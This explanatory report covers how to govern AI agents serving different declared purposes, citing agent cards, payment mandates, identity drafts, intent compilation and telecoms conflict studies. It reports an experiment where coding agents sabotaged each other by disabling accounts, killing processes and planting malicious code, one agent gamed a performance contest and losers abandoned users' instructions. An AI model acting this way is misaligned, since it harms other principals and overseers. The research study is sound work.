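# Governing AI agents that serve different declared purposes

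## Agents with different jobs in a shared setting

An AI agent is a system that plans a step towards a goal, acts on its surroundings through tools or machinery, observes the result and repeats. Many agents now work alongside agents that belong to someone else, in settings such as a company's codebase, an online market, a telecoms network or a city street. Each agent has its own job, and these jobs can conflict. Governing the agents means setting rules for how they share a setting and making sure they follow them.

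Unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops, an agent runs in a repeating loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, describes the usual design, in which a large language model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, while further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Self-driving cars and chess engines run the same sort of loop. But a chess engine can only play chess, so its purpose is obvious. A language-model agent can attempt almost any office or programming job, and its construction doesn't show which one it has been given.

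The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. An agent's *declared purpose* is its stated job, in a form that other agents, platform operators or regulators can read, such as "answer refund queries for this shop" or "move this server to the Rust programming language". A declaration tells others what to expect, but it can differ from what the principal wants and from what the agent does. One of the risk factors Reid and colleagues list is the gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example "buy me new shoes". Someone who asks for this wants shoes in the right size and at an acceptable price, but the instruction specifies neither size nor budget, and an agent that takes it literally may ignore both.

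Two agents that never exchange a message still form a multi-agent system if one edits a file that the other later reads. Many such interactions are accidental. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Customers had also begun sending their own agents to services built for people. A June 2026 funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes most existing cases as teams of agents under one principal, with mixed populations only starting to appear. Much of what is known about mixed populations therefore comes from theory and experiment rather than long experience.

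### Interference and incompatible purposes

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow hospital corridor. Each blocks the other, but both could make their deliveries if each kept to the right. This is *interference*, in which one agent's actions hinder another's, although both could reach their goals if they acted differently. Now suppose one agent's job is to keep an office at 19 degrees and another's is to keep the same office at 23. These agents have *incompatible purposes*, which are goals that cannot all be achieved whatever the agents do, so someone must choose between them or change one of the jobs.

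An Anthropic experiment shows what can happen when nobody chooses between agents' conflicting instructions. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to migrate the same Python backend (the server side of an application) to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as deliberate saboteurs and sabotaged one another in return. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code under another agent's name.

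How the fights ended depended on the model. Each model was run 120 times. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

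The setting was artificial, although behaviour in a real deployment had prompted it. Agents built on different models might behave differently, but their goals would still conflict. The truce stopped the damage without making the goals compatible, and the agents decided among themselves which two of the three instructions would go unfulfilled.

Whether two principals' requests are incompatible can depend on their wording. "Rewrite the whole backend in Rust" and "rewrite the whole backend in Go" exclude each other, but if one principal wanted a faster server and the other a smaller one, a single rewrite might serve both.

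### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) builds on this scheme, generalising many of its risks and working through scenarios in power grids and social welfare.

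*Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, meaning that the agents want the same outcome, as runners on a relay team do. Two sprinters who both want the gold medal don't share a goal in this sense, because each wants a different winner. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in simulated driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialised pair failed to leave the emergency vehicle a clear path in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the sample is small, but the drivers failed because their rules, each sensible on its own, were incompatible, not because they lacked skill. A far better driver would face the same difficulty if it had no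 time to find out which rule the other followed.

*Conflict* is failure to cooperate because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier among agents whose interests partly agree and partly clash. Falling short means that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Wars and lawsuits qualify. An example from Hammond and colleagues may also qualify, in which an automated assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant does this, restaurants fill up with reservations that will not be used.

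*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms others, as when sellers together keep prices high at their customers' expense. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a pricing program may learn that matching its rivals' prices is more profitable than undercutting them.

The scheme deliberately excludes cases where every gain to one agent is an equal loss to the others. Cooperation is then impossible by definition, so Hammond and colleagues do not count its absence as a failure. Most incompatible purposes are not of this kind. The three coding agents could not all succeed, but each of their principals would presumably have preferred a quick defeat and a working server to four hours of sabotage, so the sabotage was avoidable conflict. Once it stops, however, a Rust backend, a Go backend and a TypeScript backend may all lie on the Pareto frontier, and the definition of conflict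 does not favour one over another. Better coordination can bring the agents to the frontier, but someone with authority must choose among the outcomes on it.

Total opposition between agents may be unusual. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the 144 simplest strategic games, in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games include some common interest. The catalogue doesn't show how often agents actually meet each kind of situation, but Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues believe that pure opposition is relatively rare in life as well.

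### Who has authority over the agents

The options for dealing with a failure depend on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two agents in them share. In a *singular* setting, one organisation governs every agent. In a *federated* setting, several organisations run their own agents under rules they have all accepted, as sellers on a marketplace do. In an *open* setting, such as much of the public internet, there is no common authority, and agents have to verify strangers or distrust them. An organisation holds fewer of the available controls itself in a federated setting than in a singular one, and fewer still in an open one.

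An organisation can misjudge which setting it is in. For example, a firm that builds an automated help desk for human customers stops governing every agent in the system once a customer sends their own agent to ask questions, but the firm may still believe that it governs them all.

### A model of several agents acting at once

Theorists commonly describe such situations as a *stochastic game*, an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The standard definition, as in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a handful of parts:

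- a set of agents;
- a set of *states*, each a complete description of how things stand at one moment, with a rule for where the game starts;
- a set of *actions* open to each agent;
- *transitions*, which give the probability of every possible next state, for each present state and each combination of actions that the agents might take in it;
- a *reward* for each agent, a number that measures how well things are going for that agent in particular.

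At each step, all the agents act simultaneously. Their combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state, each agent receives its reward, and the process repeats from the new state. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With only one agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual way to model planning under uncertainty.

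No agent can work out the effect of its own action without knowing what the others will do, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents with four possible moves each have 16 joint moves, while ten such agents have more than a million.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its model with a two-by-two grid. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the south-east. A red agent starts in the south-east and earns 1 for reaching the north-west. If they land on the same square, they crash and both earn nothing. Each agent has two short routes, and without a rule neither can be sure of avoiding the other, so the most either can guarantee itself is zero. If both may move only clockwise, blue goes east while red goes west, then blue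 goes south while red goes north, and each earns its reward of 1. An anticlockwise rule would work equally well, but if one agent moved clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they would crash on their first move.

In this model, an agent's reward represents its purpose. Blue and red interfere with each other, but their purposes are compatible because a joint course of action can give both everything they seek. If they were each trying to finish alone on the same square, no such course would exist and their purposes would be incompatible. The model treats each agent's reward as a known number, but a declared purpose is normally a sentence, and turning it into a number takes considerable judgement.

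### Where the ideas come from

The clockwise rule is an example of a *shared constraint*, a limit on action that binds all the agents in a setting whatever their purposes. More specifically, it is a *social law*, a shared constraint fixed in advance and stated formally as a list of actions forbidden in given states. Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea between 1989 and 1995 in distributed AI, the field that then studied groups of interacting programs. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, a 1996 paper, gives the example of a hypothetical workplace for artificial agents, with traffic laws and a rule that every tool must go back to its storage area after use.

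The approach appealed because designers could do the work once, beforehand, and spare the agents laborious planning and negotiation while they ran. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, also from 1996, identifies the approach's weakness as its reliance on designers who control all the agents. The agents obey the law because their designers built them to, and any one of them might do better by breaking it while the rest keep it. There is no such assurance that agents with different principals will obey.

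Research on normative multi-agent systems addresses that problem. A *norm* is a rule that agents can break but that is backed by expectations or penalties. Fernandez and colleagues recount that Michael Wooldridge and others asked how well a system of rules still works when a given number of agents ignore it.

By 2020 machine learning had produced celebrated players of chess, Go and poker, all of them contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues thought the emphasis misplaced and proposed *cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how agents, human or machine, can improve their joint welfare. They organised it around four themes and illustrated each with self-driving cars:

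- *Understanding* lets a car judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- *Communication* lets it warn the vehicles behind of debris on the road.
- *Commitment* matters when a car wants to cross a busy lane, and the driver in that lane will make room only if the car is bound to move on and not stay there.
- *Institutions* include norms, laws and devices such as congestion pricing, which change what it pays every driver to do.

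The agenda also separates "vertical" coordination, between an agent and its principal, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend, concerns vertical coordination, but success at that does not ensure success at horizontal coordination. The three coding agents did their damage while trying to carry out their instructions, and they would still have had to share one backend even if they had obeyed perfectly.

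### The tasks of governance

Whoever is responsible for a shared setting has eight tasks, and most of them draw on the results of earlier ones:

1. Have each principal declare what its agent is for.
2. Find out whether the declared purposes merely interfere or are incompatible.
3. Choose shared constraints that leave every agent able to do its job.
4. State exactly which actions the rules permit an agent in its present state, given what has gone before.
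5. Decide who gives way when agents still collide, and name an *arbiter*, a person, program or institution with authority to decide between them when the rules do not settle the matter.
6. See that the agents keep the rules.
7. Keep their cooperation from turning into collusion.
8. Settle who makes the rules, and who answers for harm.

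## Declaring what each agent is for

If the principals of Anthropic's three coding agents had each posted their agent's job where the others could read it, anyone could have seen before the first edit that all three agents were going to rewrite the same code. Declaring an agent's job can't remove a conflict like this, but it lets people find the conflict before the agents do damage.

### What a declaration contains

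A useful declaration has eight parts:

- *Identity*: which agent this is.
- *Principal*: whom it acts for.
- *Goal*: the result the principal wants.
- *Completion criteria*: the test of whether the job is done, which also tells others when the agent will leave.
- *Scope of authority*: what the agent may do without asking.
- *Resources*: the files, tools, data and money it expects to use.
- *Expiry*: the time at which the declaration lapses, even if the job is unfinished.
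- *Contact*: a person who can stop the agent, and how to reach them.

Standards bodies have not settled on their own list. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asks companies what metadata is essential for identifying an AI agent.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that engineers have often confused the identity of a piece of software with that of one running copy. A declaration has to belong to the running copy. Anthropic's three agents were all the same Claude model, so nobody could have told from the model's name which of them was writing Go. As Flanagan notes, knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted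 it.

### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard, originally from Google, that lets agents from different vendors find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it can be reached, its technical capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of its skills. The provider's name and a digital signature are optional.

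An agent's card describes the service it offers, whereas a declaration of purpose describes a particular job. A travel agent's card reads the same whether today's customer wants the cheapest flight or the fastest. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documentation defines the description field as the agent's "domain of action/solution space", and the standard fields don't cover the current goal, a spending limit or an expiry date. The designers intended this. One principle in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together based on declared capabilities and need not share their plans or internal reasoning.

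Some parts of an agent's card are binding, while others are closer to advertising. A developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, treats the technical capabilities as a promise. For example, an agent whose card doesn't offer push notifications must answer a request for them with a specified error. The guide compares the examples listed under skills to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. This gives an operator that wants work a reason to oversell its agent.

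Cards also leave out the person behind a request. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how the cloud data company Eon put three specialist agents behind A2A in 2026. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origins for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A, but adoption is patchy. The project joined the Foundation in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026), but in November Rijo (2026) reported in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

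### Payment mandates

A *mandate* is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), another Google project, uses mandates for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts two "open" mandates, one with conditions on the goods and one with conditions on the payment.
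2. The user reads and signs them on a *trusted surface*, an interface that must run ordinary deterministic code and no language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs the proposed checkout. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, which a cryptographic hash ties to that one checkout.
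4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's conditions on goods. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks it against the conditions on payment.
5. Each side returns a receipt. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one, so it can't approve several purchases on one authorisation.

A mandate would make the instruction "buy me new shoes" more specific, because the user could sign for a size and a maximum price. But the specification does not define how the agent works out what the user wants in step 1. If the agent misunderstands and the user signs without reading closely, the tamper-proof mandate will record the wrong request. Mandates also cover only purchases, so they can't be used to declare that an agent is rewriting a server.

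Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026, when Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving to banks and merchants what a user approved. The Alliance is now turning both into standards. In July, AP2 was still in early pilots, according to Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a software vendor's tracker.

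### Identity drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft. Several people have submitted drafts for agents, and *OpenA2A AIP* (2026) has a longer name because other drafts already use the abbreviation AIP. Larsson's *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (2026), one of the more complete drafts, gives every agent a signed *manifest* containing a bounded mandate.

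Larsson's example is an agent that handles invoices for a Swedish firm. Its primary goal is to validate and process incoming invoices, and its forbidden goals are to approve payments or modify supplier records. It may use three tools: one reads invoices, one validates tax and one flags problems for review. It may handle invoices of up to €50,000 but needs approval above €10,000. It can spend ten cents a session, and its manifest expires after three months. The manifest covers nearly all of the eight parts, though its completion criteria are little more than an output format. It also lists another agent as the supervisor, so an outsider who wanted to stop the invoice agent could not tell from the manifest which human to contact.

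No IETF working group has adopted AITLP, and the draft expired on 5 October 2026 after its six-month term. *AgentID*, a draft on who is accountable for an agent and what it may do, has expired too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is less ambitious and has got further. It applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. One of those standards is OAuth, which lets a person give an application access to an account without handing over the password. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September. It covers proving who an agent is and what it may access, but not the agent's goal.

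The group that maintains OAuth spent the autumn asking whether the protocol's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a legal counterpart to the declared purpose, called the *intended purpose*. This is the use a provider intends for its system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

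The Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and a system's stated intended purpose largely determines whether the list covers it. A company that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank applicants has changed that purpose, so it can take on the legal duties of a provider.

These consequences give a provider more reason to be careful with an intended purpose than with the text of an agent card. But the intended purpose describes a product, and thousands of copies of it may be doing different jobs. Two coding agents could have the same intended purpose under the Act while each rewrites the same server in a different language. The statement is also written in prose for customers and regulators, with no set format that another agent could process.

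### Intent compilation

To fill in any of these forms, someone must already know what to write. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a way to work that out, called *intent compilation*, which turns a partly specified human purpose into documents that people can inspect and that bind the running system. The name comes from the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, but intent compilation starts from goals and assumptions that nobody has yet written as code.

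Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A program could search for flights at once, but it might use last year's travel policy or buy a ticket nobody had approved. Armesto and Kolb would first turn the request into four contracts:

- The *semantic* contract fixes what the principal is asking for: which traveller, which trip, which cabin and what arrival time.
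- The *evidentiary* contract fixes what the agent may rely on, such as the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old.
- The *procedural* contract fixes the method. The agent retrieves the booking, checks the policy, compares fares and places a hold, which it releases if nobody approves the change.
- The *institutional* contract fixes whose authority applies. The agent acts alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, for a fare increase of 200 or less.

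Together the contracts define a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions the agent may take on its own:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of available actions, and the four conditions hold when action a satisfies the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional contracts respectively. The agent proceeds inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either refers the matter to someone or does nothing. Often the agent can only estimate whether the conditions hold, so the probability that all four hold must reach a threshold. This threshold rises with the harm the action could do, so a fair guess may be enough for reformatting a document but not for signing a contract.

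Whatever remains unclear is a *closure gap*, which Armesto and Kolb define for each contract as one minus the probability that the contract is specific enough. If an agent puts the chance that it has understood the task at 0.7, the semantic gap is 0.3. An agent that is unsure what the request means should ask, one with an outdated policy should fetch the new version, and one without authority should seek approval. Longer reasoning doesn't help in any of these cases, because the missing facts are outside the model.

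Armesto and Kolb offer this last point as a hypothesis. They propose testing it by altering a single contract in a task while the request still looks normal, then seeing whether extra reasoning or a better contract prevents the failure. They have not run the test, and both are executives at a company that builds such tools. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a separate proposal that is also untested, supports the idea. Its "Intent" joins a plain-language goal to conditions that a program can check, such as keeping at least six months of cash in reserve. Each Intent has an expiry date and names a human who takes responsibility for anything beyond its scope. The agent can't create or change its own Intent.

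### A sample declaration

The declaration below is for an invented agent that resembles one of Anthropic's three.

| Part | Declaration | Can another party check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Coding agent 07, one running copy, with a registered public key | Yes. The agent proves that it holds the matching private key. |
| Principal | Orders team, Example Ltd | Yes, if a person with a verified role signs. |
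| Goal | Bring the order server's typical response time below 50 milliseconds; the planned method is a rewrite in Rust | No. Others can only compare the stated goal with the agent's conduct. |
| Completion criteria | All existing tests pass, and response time stays below 50 milliseconds for seven days | Yes. Anyone with access can run the tests and read the timings. |
| Scope of authority | May edit the orders folder and propose changes; may not deploy, disable accounts or stop other processes | Partly. The platform can compare this with the permissions it has granted. |
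| Resources | The orders folder, one build server, up to €200 of computing | Partly. The platform sees what the agent has used, but not what it will need. |
| Expiry | 18 December 2026, 18:00 | Yes. |
| Contact | The duty engineer, by phone, with power to suspend the agent | Yes. Someone can ring and ask for a trial suspension. |

The goal matters most for finding conflicts, but it is also the only part nobody else can verify. Its wording still helps because it separates the result from the method, so a team planning a rewrite in Go could see that the orders team might accept one.

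### How declarations fail

Many declarations will be vague. Armesto and Kolb consider a request such as "Modernize this service" open until someone states its boundaries, the behaviour to preserve and the tests to pass. Required fields help because readers notice an empty field more readily than a vague sentence. Armesto and Kolb also suggest rewording the request without changing its meaning, deriving the envelope again and comparing the two envelopes. If the permissions change with the wording, the declaration is not ready for use. Specifying and checking declarations takes people's time, and too much of this work could make a system unusable or merely move the work to reviewers. No form can settle expectations that are unspoken or disputed, and even a complete form may contain a word that two organisations interpret differently.

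A declaration can also be false. An agent might claim to compare prices for a shopper while it copies a rival's price list. The usual remedy is to tie each declaration to someone accountable for it. NIST holds that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. For companies, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a scheme built on the legal entity identifier, a code that identifies firms in financial transactions. Such schemes make it hard to deny having made a declaration, but they can't show that it is true.

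Narrow permissions protect better than a signature here, because they work even if the agent lies about its goal. An agent with a mandate for €90 can't get a larger payment approved. AP2 takes this approach and treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. Narrow permissions wouldn't stop the price-copying agent, though, because it needs no special permission to read public prices.

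An agent may depart from its declared purpose at run time even if its principal declared that purpose honestly. Larsson's draft requires software to check every tool call against the manifest before the call runs, and to block and log any call to an unlisted tool. The software must also monitor for *mandate drift*, in which an agent's behaviour gradually spreads beyond its contract. Signs of drift include larger requests, contact with unfamiliar agents and a rising share of escalated decisions. An agent is suspended immediately if it shows two warning signs within 60 seconds, from a list that also includes rapid spending and malformed output.

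These checks compare actions with a list, so an agent can depart from its purpose while using only what the list permits. The invoice agent could use a permitted tool to flag every bill from one supplier for review, delaying that supplier's payments for months. Legitimate work can also look like drift. In Larsson's own example, invoices surge on the last day of each month, and a monitor would have to learn to ignore this. Haryanto would add a second language model to judge whether an action that passes the formal checks still fits the spirit of the goal. It could make the first decision stricter but never more lenient. The second model may also misread the goal.

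Purposes also change as agents delegate. A principal asks for a pleasant, affordable hotel, the agent asks a subagent for hotels under €100, and the subagent asks another for the lowest price in town. Each step is reasonable, but the last request no longer mentions that the hotel should be pleasant. The common proposal is that authority may only narrow with each delegation. In AITLP, a child agent can have only permissions that its parent has, and it inherits all of its parent's prohibitions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposes combining this narrowing with a link from each delegation back to a human and a stated intent.

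Narrowing a subagent's authority limits the damage it can do but doesn't preserve the original purpose. The last agent in the hotel example books a bad room while staying within its authority. Passing the original goal along unchanged would help, but current protocols do little to support this. AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of its current version, and A2A doesn't even carry the identity of the person asking, which Eon had to deal with.

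A good declaration may still reveal too much. If a buyer's agent declares a maximum price, the seller may charge exactly that. Flanagan describes a traveller whose agent needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out. Declaring all this would reveal far more than a record of visits to airline websites. If services could link one person's agents across many sites, they could build a detailed picture of that person's aims.

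Disclosure also helps people work out who is liable when an agent overspends, and it lets a service tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. But Flanagan argues that these uses call for different information, and some don't require the agent's identity at all. *Selective disclosure* builds on this by showing each party only what it needs. Under AP2, an agent must reveal only the conditions relevant to the current purchase. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Verifiable Intent gives the merchant and the card issuer different views of the same authorisation.

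Selective disclosure suits a purchase because the merchant knows beforehand what to check. It is harder to use for finding conflicts between purposes, because nobody can tell which details matter until someone has seen both declarations. Within one company, a registry can hold the full declarations and publish only the resources and expiry dates. Competitors on a shared platform would have to trust its operator with their aims, which may be awkward if the operator also sells there. In an open setting, nobody can hold the declarations for everyone, so agents must reveal their aims to strangers or risk discovering a conflict only after it starts.

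## Finding out whether the purposes conflict

Anthropic's three coding agents discovered their conflict when their work disappeared. Each ran in a separate copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they were all migrating the same backend on a fourth machine. An agent that lost work had to guess why, and agents on every model guessed sabotage. In fact, other users had given reasonable instructions for the same server. Some agents worked this out late, and others never did.

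Anthropic sorted each model's 120 runs by how the conflict ended:

- *Force*: one agent cut off the others' access.
- *Passivity*: all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- *Truce*: all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or by some other means.
- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of runs unsettled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the older models' worst behaviour to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Many truces began when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. These agents apologised in notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. More capable models were not consistently better at this, since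 Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating.

A truce can also hide a conflict. The performance contests between Mythos 5 agents stopped the fighting, but the losers abandoned their jobs. A monitor that looked only for sabotage would have counted this as a success. It would have had to check each principal's completion criteria separately to detect that two of the three jobs had failed.

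### Interference in a job queue

In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs in, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, which flooded the system. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to keep asking, because one that held back would lose its place to the others. None was trying to undo another's work, but the flood of requests left almost everyone worse off. A timetable would have stopped the flood. If the system had enough capacity for every job, this was pure interference, and the timetable would also have satisfied all the agents. If it didn't, someone would still have had to choose which jobs to leave out.

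The queue and the shared backend look much the same to an agent, because in both cases its work keeps failing while other agents are active. The agents' purposes are incompatible only if no joint course of action would let every agent finish its job, and these failures can't show whether such a course exists.

Similar agents are especially likely to interfere with one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. Agents that reason alike may all choose the same resource even when many others are free.

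### Conflict types in mobile networks

Telecoms engineers have studied this problem in detail. An Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, built so that an operator can install control programs from different vendors. These programs, called xApps, read measurements, adjust settings such as transmit power and observe the result, repeating the cycle at intervals of 0.01 to 1 second. One may be designed to save energy and another to improve coverage. A single operator governs them all, but vendors usually develop and test their programs separately.

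The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that publishes the specifications, divides conflicts into *direct*, *indirect* and *implicit*. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) found the official definitions hard to apply and wrote clearer ones, with examples, in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*. The network examples below for indirect and implicit conflict are theirs, and the one for direct conflict is from *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026). The codebase examples are invented.

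| Type | How it arises | In a mobile network | In a shared codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two agents set the same thing to different values. | A coverage program and an energy-saving program both set a station's transmit power. | Two agents rewrite the same file. |
| Indirect | One agent changes something that is known to affect a result another agent is responsible for. | The coverage program tilts an antenna, and more calls drop. Another program is responsible for dropped calls. | One agent adds security checks, and the server becomes too slow for the agent responsible for speed. |
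| Implicit | One agent's change harms a result through a link that nobody has recorded. | One program moves users to neighbouring cells while another cuts the power there. | Two agents' log files together fill the disk. |

The three types also apply to the slower programs that set network policy and the faster ones inside base stations, according to the survey *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026).

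The difference between indirect and implicit conflict depends on what the operator already knows. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage* calls a conflict implicit when a change affects a measurement that the operator's records don't link to it. Once someone records the link, the next such conflict is indirect. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Wadud and colleagues call the last network example in the table implicit, but *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats a very similar case as indirect. In an example that *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) calls implicit, one program changes a cell's bandwidth, which changes how much capacity another program can share out. Engineers know that link well, so the conflict would be indirect under the first definition. This makes it hard to compare counts of each type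 from different studies.

### A numerical example

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, set up a 5G network with one base station and five phones. One program divided the station's capacity among three *slices*, which are portions of a network reserved for different services. It started with shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, and adjusted them as demand changed. Another program guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the station's whole capacity. Two conditions have to hold:

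gᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every slice i

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ ≤ 100

Here cᵢ is the share of slice i, and gᵢ is the guarantee to the phone in that slice, both as percentages of the station's capacity. Neither condition holds, because each guarantee of 40 is larger than its slice's starting share and the three guarantees add up to 120.

If only one phone had a guarantee, shares of 40%, 30% and 30% would satisfy both conditions, so the two programs would merely interfere. With three guarantees, no division works, because giving two slices 40% each leaves only 20% for the third. The guarantees are incompatible, so someone must reduce or withdraw at least one.

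Sinha and colleagues classify a guarantee above its slice's share as a direct conflict and the overbooked station as an indirect one. The operator can sometimes fix the direct conflict by changing the shares, but can't fix the indirect one that way. This difference doesn't hold for all direct and indirect conflicts. For example, two programs that demand different transmit powers from one station are in direct conflict, and no single value will satisfy both. An O-RAN type describes how a conflict arises, so the operator still has to work out whether the purposes are compatible.

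Over 276 control cycles, lasting about 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. These counts are poor evidence of how common conflicts are, because the researchers had chosen guarantees that would clash every time and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. Each clash it logged counted as three direct conflicts, one for each oversized guarantee, and one indirect conflict, for the overbooked station, so the direct total is exactly three times the indirect total. The 11 implicit conflicts were shares that kept changing back and forth, which fluctuating phone traffic could have caused without any conflict between programs.

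The detector also compared only the programs' requests and did not measure their effect on phone users. The base station treated the slices' shares as rough proportions and often let a slice exceed its share. Requests that were impossible to meet exactly may therefore have done users little harm.

### Checks before deployment

An operator can find some conflicts before any agent runs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, express each operator request as an acceptable range for some measurement, such as a delay below 400 milliseconds or a download speed above 28 megabits per second. A language model then chooses control programs to meet the requests and checks whether any two would change the same setting or affect the same measurement. It can't check in advance for implicit conflicts, which arise through unrecorded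 links, so it treats them as a risk to watch for.

Conflicts between purposes can be easy to spot when the purposes are stated as ranges. If one agent must keep an office between 18 and 20 degrees and another must keep it between 22 and 24, no temperature satisfies both. If the ranges are 18 to 21 and 20 to 24, any temperature from 20 to 21 does. Li and colleagues call the first case *objective incompatibility*, meaning a conflict that remains whichever programs the operator assigns.

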